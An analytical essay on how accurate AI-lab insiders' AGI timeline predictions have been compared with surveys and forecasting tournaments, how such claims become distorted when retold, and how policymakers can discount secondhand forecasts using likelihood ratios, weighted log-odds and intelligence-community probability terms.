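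### How the choice of question changes the winner

Suppose an insider gives both AGI and a gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2025, while survey respondents give each 5%. The insider's figures are invented, but the survey figure for the olympiad is realistic because it lies between the tournament's figures of 2.3% and 8.6%.

| Event by the end of 2025 | Happened? | Insider's Brier score | Survey's Brier score |
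|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | No | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Olympiad gold | Yes | 0.25 | 0.9025 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.4525 |

The survey wins easily on AGI and loses badly on the olympiad. Over a longer list, the insider's average stays at 0.25 whatever happens. If a share *h* of the events come true, the survey's average is

0.9025*h* + 0.0025(1 − *h*) = 0.0025 + 0.9*h*

The survey and the insider score equally when *h*, the share of events that happen, is 0.275. With ten questions, the survey wins if two events happen and the insider wins if three do. Whoever compiles the list of past predictions can therefore change the winner, even unintentionally, by including a few more missed AGI dates or a few more benchmarks that AI passed early.

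Neither forecaster in this example shows skill at telling the two events apart. Someone who gave AGI 5% and the olympiad 50% would average 0.13, about half the insider's score. A useful forecaster has to expect rapid progress on particular abilities without assuming that AGI will follow immediately.

### Which group did better on what

| Subject | Surveys, tournaments and panels | Insiders and former insiders | Closer so far |
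|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores and mathematics | Usually too slow since 2022 | Usually too fast, by less | Insiders |
| Physical robots | Some milestones too early | Much too early | Formal forecasters |
| AGI by dates that have passed | 10% by 2025, in the 2016 survey | Several dates missed | Formal forecasters |
| AGI by later dates | Mostly 2030 to 2050 | Mostly 2026 to 2029 | Unknown |
| Revenue of AI companies | Too low | Too low in *AI 2027* | Neither |
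| Effects on jobs and GDP | Small so far, as most expected | Expected change sooner | Formal forecasters |

The insiders' advantage on capabilities is their least secure, because it depends heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these subjects automatically, which makes it easier to train AI on them.

Revenue grew faster than almost everybody expected. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, written by a group led by a former insider, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year. Part of the error in the 2025 survey came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculated that even tripling the correct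 figure would have given only $19.2 billion, while actual revenue was $30.4 billion.

Forecasters did not always underestimate financial measures. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from a contest that began before ChatGPT. Metaculus users underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' market value, but that error could be due to chance. Averaged over all the questions, the errors cancelled out and the forecasts looked unbiased.

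Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and it hasn't had one. This is compatible with AI companies' higher-than-expected revenue, because $100 billion is only about 0.1% of the world's annual output. Their sales could beat every forecast for another year or two and still barely change either measure.

The scores for AGI could reverse quickly. If AGI arrived at the end of 2028, the 2023 survey's median of 2047 would be about 18 years too late, while Musk's guess of 2025 would be three years too early. If AGI still hadn't arrived by 2040, every date in the insiders' current range would be more than a decade too early.

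## Why insider predictions err, and what is lost when they are passed on

Insiders' predicted dates for AGI have mostly been too early, partly for reasons that have little to do with the technology. Labs attract optimists, predicting a near date helps labs raise money, and colleagues influence one another. But insiders see unreleased models before anyone else, which ought to make their predictions more accurate. People who repeat a prediction tend to drop the details that would let anyone check it.

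### Who chooses to work at a lab

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge University, thinks the gap between academics and AI companies may simply reflect career choices. People who are very optimistic about current techniques are "probably more likely to go and work at one of the companies", he says in Barfield's *Startups and academics clash* (2025). The same article cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, where over three-quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

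A modest difference in who applies can produce a large difference in opinion. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI within ten years. If 10% of them join a lab, and only 2% of the other 800 do, the lab gets 20 believers and 16 doubters. About 56% of the lab then expects AGI within ten years, compared with 20% of the field, even though nobody there has learned anything new.

This doesn't show that the lab is wrong. Someone who understood early how well large models would work had a good reason to join a company building them, and universities may attract doubters in the same way. Selection also can't explain changes in one person's prediction, such as Hassabis's move to an earlier date, since he ran Google DeepMind in 2023 and still runs it.

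### Money, and reasons that stay secret

AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, and predicting that AGI is near helps justify the cost. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that businesses have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Such predictions can also help with recruitment, since engineers may prefer to join a project that looks close to success. Even in 2017, Sutskever's email about AGI was partly a request for funds.

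In a 2019 essay, *The AI Timelines Scam*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor described an unnamed organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. It said many of its reasons were secret, because revealing them would help people build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this "a really good lie", since no one could disprove it.

Taylor argued that funders reward optimism. Her example was the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019. By her account, the project received €1.3 billion from the European Union, and many people considered it a failure long before the deadline.

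Fear of a rival can have a similar effect. When Japan began its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, American companies formed a research consortium in response and the US Defense Department started a large programme of its own. The Japanese project fell well short of its goals. Taylor saw a parallel in the claim that somebody else will build AGI soon, so "we" must build it first.

She also thought the field discouraged sceptics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research in 1965, recalled that colleagues at MIT "dared not be seen having lunch with me".

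Taylor concluded that these pressures bias estimates towards early dates, and that outsiders should trust them less. She blamed motivated reasoning and, despite the title of her piece, didn't think most of the people involved were consciously lying. She thought it possible but unlikely that some researchers had real private evidence.

Companies' bias doesn't make their claim false. One commenter also replied that most of the people they knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, and that many of the people Taylor criticized were professors. Another commenter pointed out that nonprofits and universities have incentives too, because people seek their advice when a technology seems dangerous, so working at a nonprofit is weaker evidence of neutrality than it first appears.

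Others saw pressure to predict distant dates instead. AI funding had collapsed before when researchers promised too much, so some researchers thought distant dates were more respectable. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three of the field's best-known researchers, had all said publicly that AGI was far away.

Researchers can also keep their reasons secret in good faith. A physicist who worked out in 1940 how to build an atomic bomb would have had good reason not to explain it. One commenter suggested, as a compromise, that researchers publish their probabilities and say how much of their confidence rests on reasons they won't share.

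These replies are convincing against the charge of a "scam". They are weaker against Taylor's point about secret reasons. An honest lab and a self-deceiving one could both claim to have evidence they can't reveal, so an outsider learns little from the claim.

Six years later, one of the commenters who had shared some of Taylor's doubts wrote that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and that its boosters had been right about the direction, "whatever their incentives". The concession covered AI's importance but not the predicted dates. Taylor had cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, and that deadline is more than two years away.

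### Ten voices, one opinion

Staff at AI labs talk to one another constantly, and also to a small circle of outsiders who work on AI risk. In 2019 Riceissa asked on LessWrong whether a rumour from that circle was true. At least two people had said that the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, were very confident that AGI would come soon.

One commenter replied that the situation was like a crowd of fifty at a railway station. When a train is cancelled, only a few passengers can see which platform the replacement will use, and the rest follow them. The commenter had sometimes been first off a train at an unfamiliar station, guessed which way to walk, and watched everyone else follow.

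When people set aside their own evidence to follow the judgments of others, economists call it an information cascade. Suppose two people at a lab conclude from their own analysis that AGI will arrive in 2027. A third has weak evidence for a later date but assumes the other two know something, and so also says 2027. The fourth now hears three people agree. By the time a journalist interviews ten of them, the date sounds like a consensus, although it rests on two people's analyses, or on a single analysis if those two worked together.

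The same commenter acknowledged that following better-informed people is often sensible, but worried that people were being asked to follow while the leaders recommended keeping the reasons private.

MIRI's published position was milder than the rumour. MIRI said its researchers had no consensus, and together gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI *not* arriving by around 2035. Riceissa replied that this didn't sound like the private remarks. Both accounts could be accurate if the leaders were more worried than the average researcher.

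Lab staff don't all take their predictions from the same person. OpenAI's employees gave widely differing dates in their vote, and Irpan's median of 2045 is far from the dates Google DeepMind's leaders give. Such copying is probably more of a problem among the few executives whose dates reach the press.

### What insiders see first

Insiders learn some things months before the public does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects several examples. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent on running models to write code had grown a hundredfold in six months. Its staff could have followed that growth from the start of the year.

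Inside information can also mislead. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the model Claude Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive, but the paper gives reasons to think this is too high. The result was more modest in a comparison of research decisions, where the model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

In May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system would be able to "autonomously build its own successor". In August 2025, experts and superforecasters had given an 8% to 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The forecasts cover different events, and Clark had nine more months of public news, so the gap between them doesn't measure his inside knowledge.

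The best-known argument against trusting insiders is *Is AI progress slowing down?*, published on 18 December 2024 by the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor. News reports had just revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all having trouble with their next models. Industry leaders had assured people for years that making models larger would keep improving them, and some now said that progress would come from letting models "think" for longer.

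Narayanan and colleagues accepted that insiders have private information, but thought it put them at most a few months ahead, because so many companies were close to the frontier. A lead that short matters little in a three-year forecast. They also doubted that insiders knew as much as they implied. Some insiders had long hinted at alarming secrets, but the whistleblowers who came forward turned out to be relying mostly on the same speculation about AI's capabilities and safety as everyone else.

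They also did not think technical skill was a strong reason to defer. They argued that universities have plenty of it, that most AI forecasts are crude extrapolations of trends, and that business and social factors matter at least as much. Self-driving cars were their main example of industry leaders being too optimistic. Sarma and colleagues are more neutral. They say that AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast, and that there is no empirical basis for deciding which kind of knowledge matters more for AGI.

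Commercial interest was the "huge and obvious" reason to discount insiders. At OpenAI, Sutskever had an incentive to promote scaling because the company needed money. By late 2024 he was running a start-up with much less capital than its rivals and saying that the age of scaling was over. TIME wrote that a breakdown in scaling would "conveniently help level the playing field". But a motive is easy to find for almost any statement, and Sutskever may also have changed his mind because the larger models had disappointed him.

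OpenAI announced its o3 model two days after the essay appeared. *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* describes a journalist who had just drafted an article for *TIME* arguing that progress was stalling, and who thought o3 undermined that argument. The day after the announcement, several major newspapers and magazines still carried headlines about a slowdown. OpenAI's researchers had known more than the public about what was coming.

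This partly supports the essay and partly counts against it. The lead lasted weeks or months, as Narayanan and colleagues had said, and they had also predicted rapid short-term gains from letting models think for longer. But a three-month lead covers half of a six-month forecast and only a twelfth of a three-year one, so insiders deserve more trust than the essay gave them when they predict what the next model will do.

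Two years later, its claim that insiders are "making similar guesses as everyone else" looks too strong for test scores and mathematics, where insiders' predictions have been more accurate than those from surveys and tournaments. Private information may not be the reason, since an outsider who was more optimistic than average would also have done well.

The essay's warning about AI's effects on society has held up better. Altman has admitted that he underestimated how slowly companies would change, and Amodei's forecast about AI-written code was wrong outside a few companies. In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor went further and argued that AGI isn't a useful threshold. As the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their view, AI's impact depends on how it spreads over the long term, not on sudden breakthroughs. If so, a government would learn less from even an accurate date for AGI than it might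 expect.

Some errors come from the habits of the field, whatever people's motives. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* points out that machine learning grew up on tasks such as placing adverts, where mistakes do little harm. Researchers got used to calling a problem solved once a system did well on a laboratory test. A self-driving car or a medical system must also handle countless rare situations, and handling them can take most of the effort. Sutskever's forecast for the robot hand went wrong in much the same way. A correct proof has no rare situations left to handle, which may be one reason insiders were less wrong about theorems than about robots.

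### What a retelling removes

A useful prediction includes a definition of what is being predicted, a probability, any conditions, and the date it was made. The following chain is invented, but each step is the kind of thing people say.

| Invented speaker | Wording | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer at a lab, March 2022, asked about AI that can do most remote jobs | "30% within five years, if scaling holds" | Nothing |
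| Her friend, that summer | "She sees a real chance of AGI within five years, if scaling holds" | The definition and the number |
| The friend's colleague, 2023 | "Someone at the lab thinks AGI is about five years off" | The condition |
| A social media post, March 2024 | "The lab expects AGI in five years" | The speaker and the date |

Suppose the engineer thought scaling had a 60% chance of holding, and that such AI had only a 5% chance of arriving by the deadline if it didn't. Her overall probability was

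0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.20

She therefore gave a 20% chance that AI could do most remote jobs by March 2027. Although nobody in the chain lied, a reader of the post would think that a whole company gave AGI more than a 50% chance of arriving by March 2029.

The other changes make the prediction bolder, but losing the date extends its deadline by two years. If people keep repeating "in five years", the deadline keeps moving later, so the prediction can't be shown to be wrong.

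Predictions can lose their caveats and original terms when people repeat them. In October 2024, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The Decoder reported both parts. Five months later, Barfield quoted only the part about 2026 and applied it to AGI.

In a five-hour interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024, Amodei got to 2026 or 2027 by extending recent trends, and he listed things that could derail them. Averbook's summary, *Alex Fridman interviewed Dario Amodei, CEO of Claude*, which another website reposted, turned this into "Super intelligent AI by 2026-2027". It called the dates a "conservative estimate" and added that internal data suggested it could happen sooner. The summary thus presented an extrapolation with caveats as a cautious forecast backed by secret evidence. Its title also gets Fridman's first name and Amodei's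 company wrong.

Critics also drop qualifications when they repeat predictions, and the bolder version is easier to ridicule or promote. Marcus described Amodei's 2023 remark as a claim that AGI would come in two to three years, although Amodei was talking about a model that would seem well educated in an hour's conversation.

Notes from a talk can also leave out the question the speaker was answering. After Altman's online session in September 2021, one attendee's notes recorded that GPT-5 "might be able to pass the Turing test". Another attendee remembered that someone had asked how far away this was, and that Altman had said it was feasible soon but would take so much effort that OpenAI was unlikely to try. No one can check these accounts against a recording or transcript, because Altman had agreed to speak only if none was made. The note-taker later removed the notes, and Altman said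 he liked being able to talk to the group in an "off the record-ish way".

### The GPT-5 tweet

On 27 March 2023 Siqi Chen (2023), the co-founder of a financial software company, tweeted that he had "been told" that GPT-5 would finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to achieve AGI. He didn't say who had told him. When a reader replied that Altman hadn't seemed to believe this in a recent interview, Chen answered that he thought GPT-5 would get there "for some reasonable definition".

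He soon added a correction saying he hadn't meant that this was a consensus at OpenAI, only that "non zero people there believe it will get there". In an archived copy of the thread, the original tweet has 2,712 likes and the correction has 136.

The press changed the claim further:

- Inquirer Technology's *GPT-5 Might Think Like A Human And Launch This Year* (2023) turned the end of training into a possible launch in December.
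- International Business Times' *GPT-5 Could Release By End Of The Year* reported that GPT-5 was expected to achieve AGI by December, though Chen had given that date only for the end of training.
- Fox Business' *New AI upgrade could be indistinguishable from humans* (2023) included the correction, but called Chen an "expert" and a "tech insider". He was an insider in the technology industry, not at OpenAI.

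On 13 April Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be "for some time", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). He added that an early version of an open letter calling for a pause in AI development had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training the model. In May he told a Senate hearing under oath that OpenAI was not training GPT-5.

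GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 20 months after the rumoured end of its training, and it wasn't AGI under any common definition, so the schedule was wrong. The corrected claim about beliefs is probably true but not very informative, because almost any optimistic forecast will have at least one believer at a company with hundreds of employees.

A later rumour about Anthropic spread in a similar way. Someone posted online that they had "heard from 2 people" that the company internally expected AGI in six to twelve months, and advised readers to plan their finances accordingly. The post cited no document and named no employee. The rumour may have started with Amodei's remarks at Davos in January 2026, when he gave a similar time frame for AI doing the work of software engineers. If so, the people who passed it on left out what he had said AI would be able to do.

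### How many claims lead back to a source

In late 2025, a LessWrong commenter wrote that they had "heard" that Amodei once predicted AGI by 2024. They said they couldn't find a source and asked for one, or for a correction, but nobody seems to have provided either.

The 2024 prediction could have originated in an older rumour. In the discussion that Riceissa started in 2019, one person recalled hearing from machine learning researchers who had attended a conference in January 2017. They had said that Amodei talked a lot about short timelines there, and that everyone, including MIRI, was now scared. Another commenter said that the idea of MIRI's staff deferring to Amodei on timelines was "not even remotely reasonable". Nobody confirmed or denied the account of what Amodei said, and no version of it includes a year for AGI. The 2024 prediction therefore shouldn't count against his record.

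The table lists eight relayed claims about what insiders expected between 2015 and 2022. It includes the 2024 claim attributed to Amodei, although nobody has said when he is supposed to have made it.

| Claim | Who passed it on | Earliest source |
|---|---|---|
| Legg gives AGI a 50% chance by 2028 | LessWrong commenter, 2019 | Legg's own words, 2011 |
| OpenAI staff worry that AGI will come sooner than they had thought | Zilis, 2018 | Her email, repeating Altman |
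| Half of OpenAI expects AGI within 15 years | Hao, 2020 | Her article |
| Altman gives AGI a 50% chance by the early 2030s | Attendee, 2021 | Disputed notes, no recording |
| Amodei talks about short timelines at a conference | LessWrong commenter, 2019 | None found |
| Amodei predicts AGI by 2024 | LessWrong commenter, 2025 | None found |
| Kaplan expects AGI in the late 2020s | LessWrong commenter, 2022 | None found from before the comment |
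| Hassabis expects AGI in the late 2020s | LessWrong commenter, 2022 | None found from before the comment |

Only one of the eight claims traces back to the speaker's own words. Three trace back only to someone who attended the event or had contact with the company, and four have no source. The true share of traceable claims is probably higher, because people who know a prediction's source usually quote the original, so it doesn't circulate as a rumour.

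A claim without a source can still be right. The commenter who cited Legg in 2019 had only the 2011 interview as evidence. Asked whether Legg still gave the same odds, the commenter could only say that someone closer to the field had probably told them so. Legg confirmed this publicly in 2023. Another commenter has since remembered Legg's date as 2030 "for the past two decades", which is later than any best guess he is known to have given.

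Some claims will never be traceable because the speakers wanted to stay anonymous. One LessWrong user recalls a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy, and still won't name them. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and miss the warning that it was dangerous.

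## How policymakers can discount a secondhand prediction

A policymaker who hears secondhand that a lab expects AGI in three years should usually raise their own estimate of that probability by only a few percentage points. Finding out what the insider said will help more than any formula, because the original prediction may have given a lower probability or referred to an easier milestone. Some policies are cheap enough to be worth adopting at almost any plausible probability.

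### What officials have heard

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) page lists four witnesses for a hearing on 17 September 2024. Two of them talked about when AGI might arrive: William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February after three years there, and Helen Toner, who had served on its board until November 2023. The table lists their statements with others that legislators and officials heard or passed on.

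| When | Speaker and setting | Date given | Firsthand or relayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei, Senate hearing | AI could help create bioweapons in as little as two years | Firsthand, but not about AGI |
| September 2024 | Saunders, written testimony | AGI "plausible" in "as little as three years" | Firsthand |
| September 2024 | Saunders, answering a question | "At least a 10% chance" of catastrophically dangerous AI in about three years | Firsthand |
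| September 2024 | Toner, written testimony | "10 or 20 years" for many lab staff, "1-3 years" for some | Relayed |
| September 2024 | Senator Blumenthal, opening the hearing | "One to three years" | Relayed |
| March 2025 | Ezra Klein, introducing Ben Buchanan | AGI in "just a couple of years", during Trump's term | Relayed |
| March 2025 | Buchanan, as another writer described his view | Transformative AI likely by the end of the decade | His own view, retold |
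| May 2025 | Ursula von der Leyen, budget speech | AI approaches human reasoning "already next year" | Relayed, with no source named |

*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) uses the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI but gives no probability. Saunders gave one only at the end of the hearing, when the chair, Richard Blumenthal, asked the witnesses when AI would be as smart as people. He answered that when he had thought about this, he had seen at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, but added that it would probably take longer (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

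Dangerous AI and AGI are different events, so the 10% may not be his probability for AGI. But it suggests that by "plausible" he meant something well below even odds. A later TIME article repeated "as little as three years" but left out the 10%.

*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) described what other people believed, and Toner said she didn't know how long there was to prepare. She presented one to three years and 10 or 20 years as views that different lab employees held at the same time. In his opening statement, Blumenthal treated 10 or 20 years as the older idea and called one to three years "the latest prediction". If he was drawing on Toner's testimony, as the matching numbers suggest, he presented a minority view as the current one.

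Buchanan was the top AI adviser in the Biden White House. The description of his New York Times interview with Klein, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, says that lab employees, researchers who follow their work and former White House officials had all told Klein that AGI was close. Buchanan was one of the people who had contacted him. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* gave Buchanan's forecast as "before the end of the decade", which is about a year after Trump's term ends. It replaced AGI with "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, Marcus complained that Klein had spoken "with too much certainty".

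Von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made her remark while arguing for a more flexible EU budget, and contrasted it with an earlier expectation of about 2050 (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission for its evidence. Combs reported the group's complaint that she had relied on Amodei, Altman and Huang (Combs, 2025, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*).

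L'Indipendente's *La Commissione europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) lists a fourth expert, Yoshua Bengio, and says the Commission also cited scientific literature and its staff's professional knowledge. The complaint, as Combs reported it, therefore made her claim look less well supported than it was. Although 2026 is nearly over, nobody can score the claim because she never defined "approach human reasoning".

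### Four steps before changing an estimate

1. Trace the claim to the person who made it, or at least to someone who heard them make it.
2. Recover what they predicted, with what probability, by what date and on what conditions.
3. Count how many people reached the view independently, leaving out those who are repeating it.
4. Update, by an amount that reflects how often such claims circulate when they are false.

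For Saunders, the first two steps account for most of the discount. They turn "AGI in three years" into roughly a 10% chance of something dangerous in three years, though it would probably take longer. An official who already gave AGI a 10% chance in that period would have little reason to change their mind.

The second step may fail because the speaker had no clear idea of what would count as AGI. Margaret Mitchell, another witness and a former Google researcher, told the senators that she didn't know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence. She preferred to ask which tasks a system could do. An official can ask anyone who passes on a date for AGI which tasks the system would be able to do.

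The third step reduces the apparent agreement among Klein's callers. Klein named three groups, but by his own description one of them follows the work of another. Saunders and Toner aren't clearly independent either. Both knew OpenAI from the inside, and Saunders may have been one of the people whose views Toner was describing.

### How much a report should count

Suppose an official thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within three years. A colleague then mentions that people at a lab expect it by then, but can't say who. The official thinks there was a 90% chance of hearing such a report if AGI will arrive by then, and a 60% chance if it won't. The second figure is high because labs attract optimists, predicting early dates helps labs raise money, and people repeat bold claims.

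The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Multiplying the official's original odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

(0.10 ÷ 0.90) × 1.5 = 0.167

The odds that the claim is true are therefore one to six, a probability of about 14%. Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 such cases, AGI would arrive by the predicted date in 100, and the official would hear the claim in 90 of those. The official would also hear it in 540 of the 900 cases in which AGI didn't arrive by that date. The claim would therefore be true in 90 of the 630 cases in which the official heard it.

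The result depends heavily on the 0.6 probability that a false claim would reach the official. The estimate would rise to 25% if that probability were 0.3, but would barely move, to 10.5%, if it were 0.85.

The official can check the two figures by working out what their estimate would be if they had heard no such report. With these figures, it would fall from 10% to less than 3%. If that drop seems too large, the official should lower the 0.9 or raise the 0.6, and either change makes the report weaker evidence.

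A second report from the same source adds almost nothing. If the colleague and a newspaper both got the story from one engineer, the newspaper would be about equally likely to print it whether she was right or wrong. The newspaper report's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the estimate stays at 14%. If the two reports were independent, the estimate would rise to 20%. An official who heard one engineer's view ten times and counted each retelling as independent would reach 86%.

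The official should also allow for the possibility that the colleague has the claim badly wrong. Suppose the chance of this is 50%, and that a garbled version would reach the official with probability 0.75 whether or not AGI is near. The ratio then falls to about 1.2 and the estimate to 12%.

Policymakers may already have counted insiders' views. If their 10% estimate came from a forecasting site whose users read the labs' statements, it already reflects those views, so hearing them again is a poor reason to raise the estimate.

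### Two other methods

If the official knows the insider's probability, they can average it with their own. Suppose the insider gave AGI a 50% chance within three years. The usual scale for this is log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 for a 50% chance and −2.20 for 10%. With 30% of the weight on the insider and 70% on the official's own estimate:

0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−2.20) = −1.54

Converting back gives a probability of about 18%. Averaging the two percentages directly would give 22%, because that method is less sensitive to how confident the lower estimate is. If the insider had said 10%, as Saunders did about dangerous AI, the average would stay at 10%.

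If the official knows only the insider's date, they can lengthen the predicted wait in proportion to past delays. Todd's rule of thumb is that a company leader's "six months" means six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. By that rule, Saunders's earliest estimate of three years becomes three to nine years, and his date of September 2027 becomes a range from September 2027 to September 2033.

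This method gives a range of dates, which can be converted to a probability by assuming that three years was the insider's median and that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. Without any stretching, the chance of AGI within three years is 50%. If the median is really nine years, the chance is about 21%. Both are higher than the results of the other two methods because stretching an insider's date doesn't use the official's original 10%.

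| Method | Result | What it assumes | Evidence for the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 14% | The official can judge how often true and false claims would reach them | Mostly judgement |
| Weighted log-odds | 18% | The insider deserves a fixed share of the weight | None for AGI |
| Stretched horizon | Three to nine years | AGI will come, and will be late by about as much as smaller advances | Company leaders' forecasts over 18 months |

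The evidence behind all of these numbers is thin. A historian could improve the 0.6 by counting how often people claimed before December 2023 that AGI was three years away, since all of those claims were false. No similar count is possible for the 0.9, because no one has yet observed a period when AGI was three years away.

The 30% weight for the insider is also arbitrary. A weight of 10% would give 12%, and equal weights would give 25%. The delay ratios come from real forecasts, but a rule based on predictions made a few months ahead may not work for predictions made years ahead. The rule also leaves out the worst cases, such as OpenAI's robot hand, which took 11 times as long as one of Sutskever's forecasts allowed.

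### Testing the discount

Policymakers can discount an insider's prediction too much. Formal forecasts have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and in mathematics, so replacing an insider's number with a survey median would have made the prediction less accurate on those questions. For example, an insider who gave AI a 50% chance of olympiad gold would have more than tripled their Brier score (lower is better) by adopting the tournament experts' 8.6%.

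Several discounts can be tested on Sutskever's prediction about theorems, for which the actual wait was almost nine years. The table combines his date with the one from the 2016 survey of researchers. Its two averages use the logarithms of the waits, so a date three times too early counts as much as one three times too late.

| Method, applied in July 2017 | Expected wait | Result |
|---|---|---|
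| Accept Sutskever's date | 3 years | Three times too short |
| Stretch it by 1 to 3 | 3 to 9 years | Correct, at the very end of the range |
| Give him and the survey equal weight | 12 years | 1.4 times too long |
| Give him 30% and the survey 70% | 21 years | 2.4 times too long |
| Accept the survey's date | 49 years | More than five times too long |

A partial discount did best, and the 30% weight was too low. But this is one prediction, and his forecast about robots in the same email supports the opposite conclusion. Tripling his timeline for "completely solved" robotics moves the date to July 2026, which has also passed.

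The size of the discount should therefore depend on the subject. An official can reasonably give insiders' predictions more weight on mathematics and programming than on robots or the effect of AI on jobs. AGI requires progress on many kinds of task, including some that insiders have predicted badly, so their accurate predictions about mathematics aren't enough to justify a lighter discount on their AGI predictions.

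### Grades for sources and words for probability

Many military and police services already grade uncertain reports with the Admiralty Code, which gives each report a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. F and 6 mean that the grader can't judge. The two grades are separate because a source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular report is true.

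Toner's remark might deserve a B2 as a report of what lab staff believed, for a usually reliable source and probably true information. She had served on OpenAI's board, and Saunders told the same hearing that many people at the company talked about similar things. As evidence of when AGI will arrive, it might deserve only a B6, because no one in 2024 could confirm the date. Someone who remembered only the B would give the prediction too much credit.

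American intelligence agencies have also adopted fixed words for probability, as Kent had wanted. *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (ICD 203), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires analysts to use one of two sets of terms and gives each pair of terms a probability range.

| Standard term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1% to 5% |
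| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5% to 20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20% to 45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45% to 55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55% to 80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80% to 95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95% to 99% |

On this scale, the official's original 10%, the 14% from the likelihood ratio and the 18% from the weighted average are all "very unlikely", so the secondhand report doesn't change the label. The label could also make a serious risk sound negligible. Saunders left his job partly because of a 10% chance of catastrophe. A briefing on AGI should therefore give the number as well as the label.

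The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence. According to the National Intelligence University, analysts had used confidence language without defining it in the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. In 2004 Congress required agencies to express uncertainty and confidence properly. An official might say that AGI is very unlikely to arrive within three years, then add in a separate sentence that they have low confidence in this judgement. Low confidence means that one good piece of evidence could change the estimate a lot.

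None of these tools can recover a probability that the insider never gave. An aide who hears "it could happen by 2027" and writes "unlikely" has added a probability of 20% to 45%. The tools may also be too slow for everyday use. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief thought analysts seldom used the seven-point scale, partly because much of their best work is a quick email or phone call. Predictions about AGI often reach officials the same way, so it may be more realistic to expect officials to ask who made the prediction, what that person meant and how likely they thought it was.

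### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues advise governments not to build plans around a single date. They compare AGI with a conflict over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. Planners should choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and poorly prepared for, including one in which AGI arrives soon. They should also decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

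They suggest two such triggers. One is AI completing multi-week software projects without human help. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is far away.

The first trigger is fairly clear and hasn't been met, since agents can reliably work alone for hours but not weeks. The second is as hard to judge as some definitions of AGI. OpenAI's agents may or may not have already automated half of its research, depending on whether a scorer measures hours, tasks or decisions.

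Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that would set off a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and governments didn't change course dramatically after any one of them. A trigger should start a review, because officials can't know in advance what response will make sense.

The evidence policymakers should look for also depends on the policy. They should apply security rules when a dangerous capability first appears in a lab, because it can do harm before anyone sells it. Governments can wait for signs of job losses before helping displaced workers, but they have to prepare earlier because passing the laws and setting up the programmes takes years.

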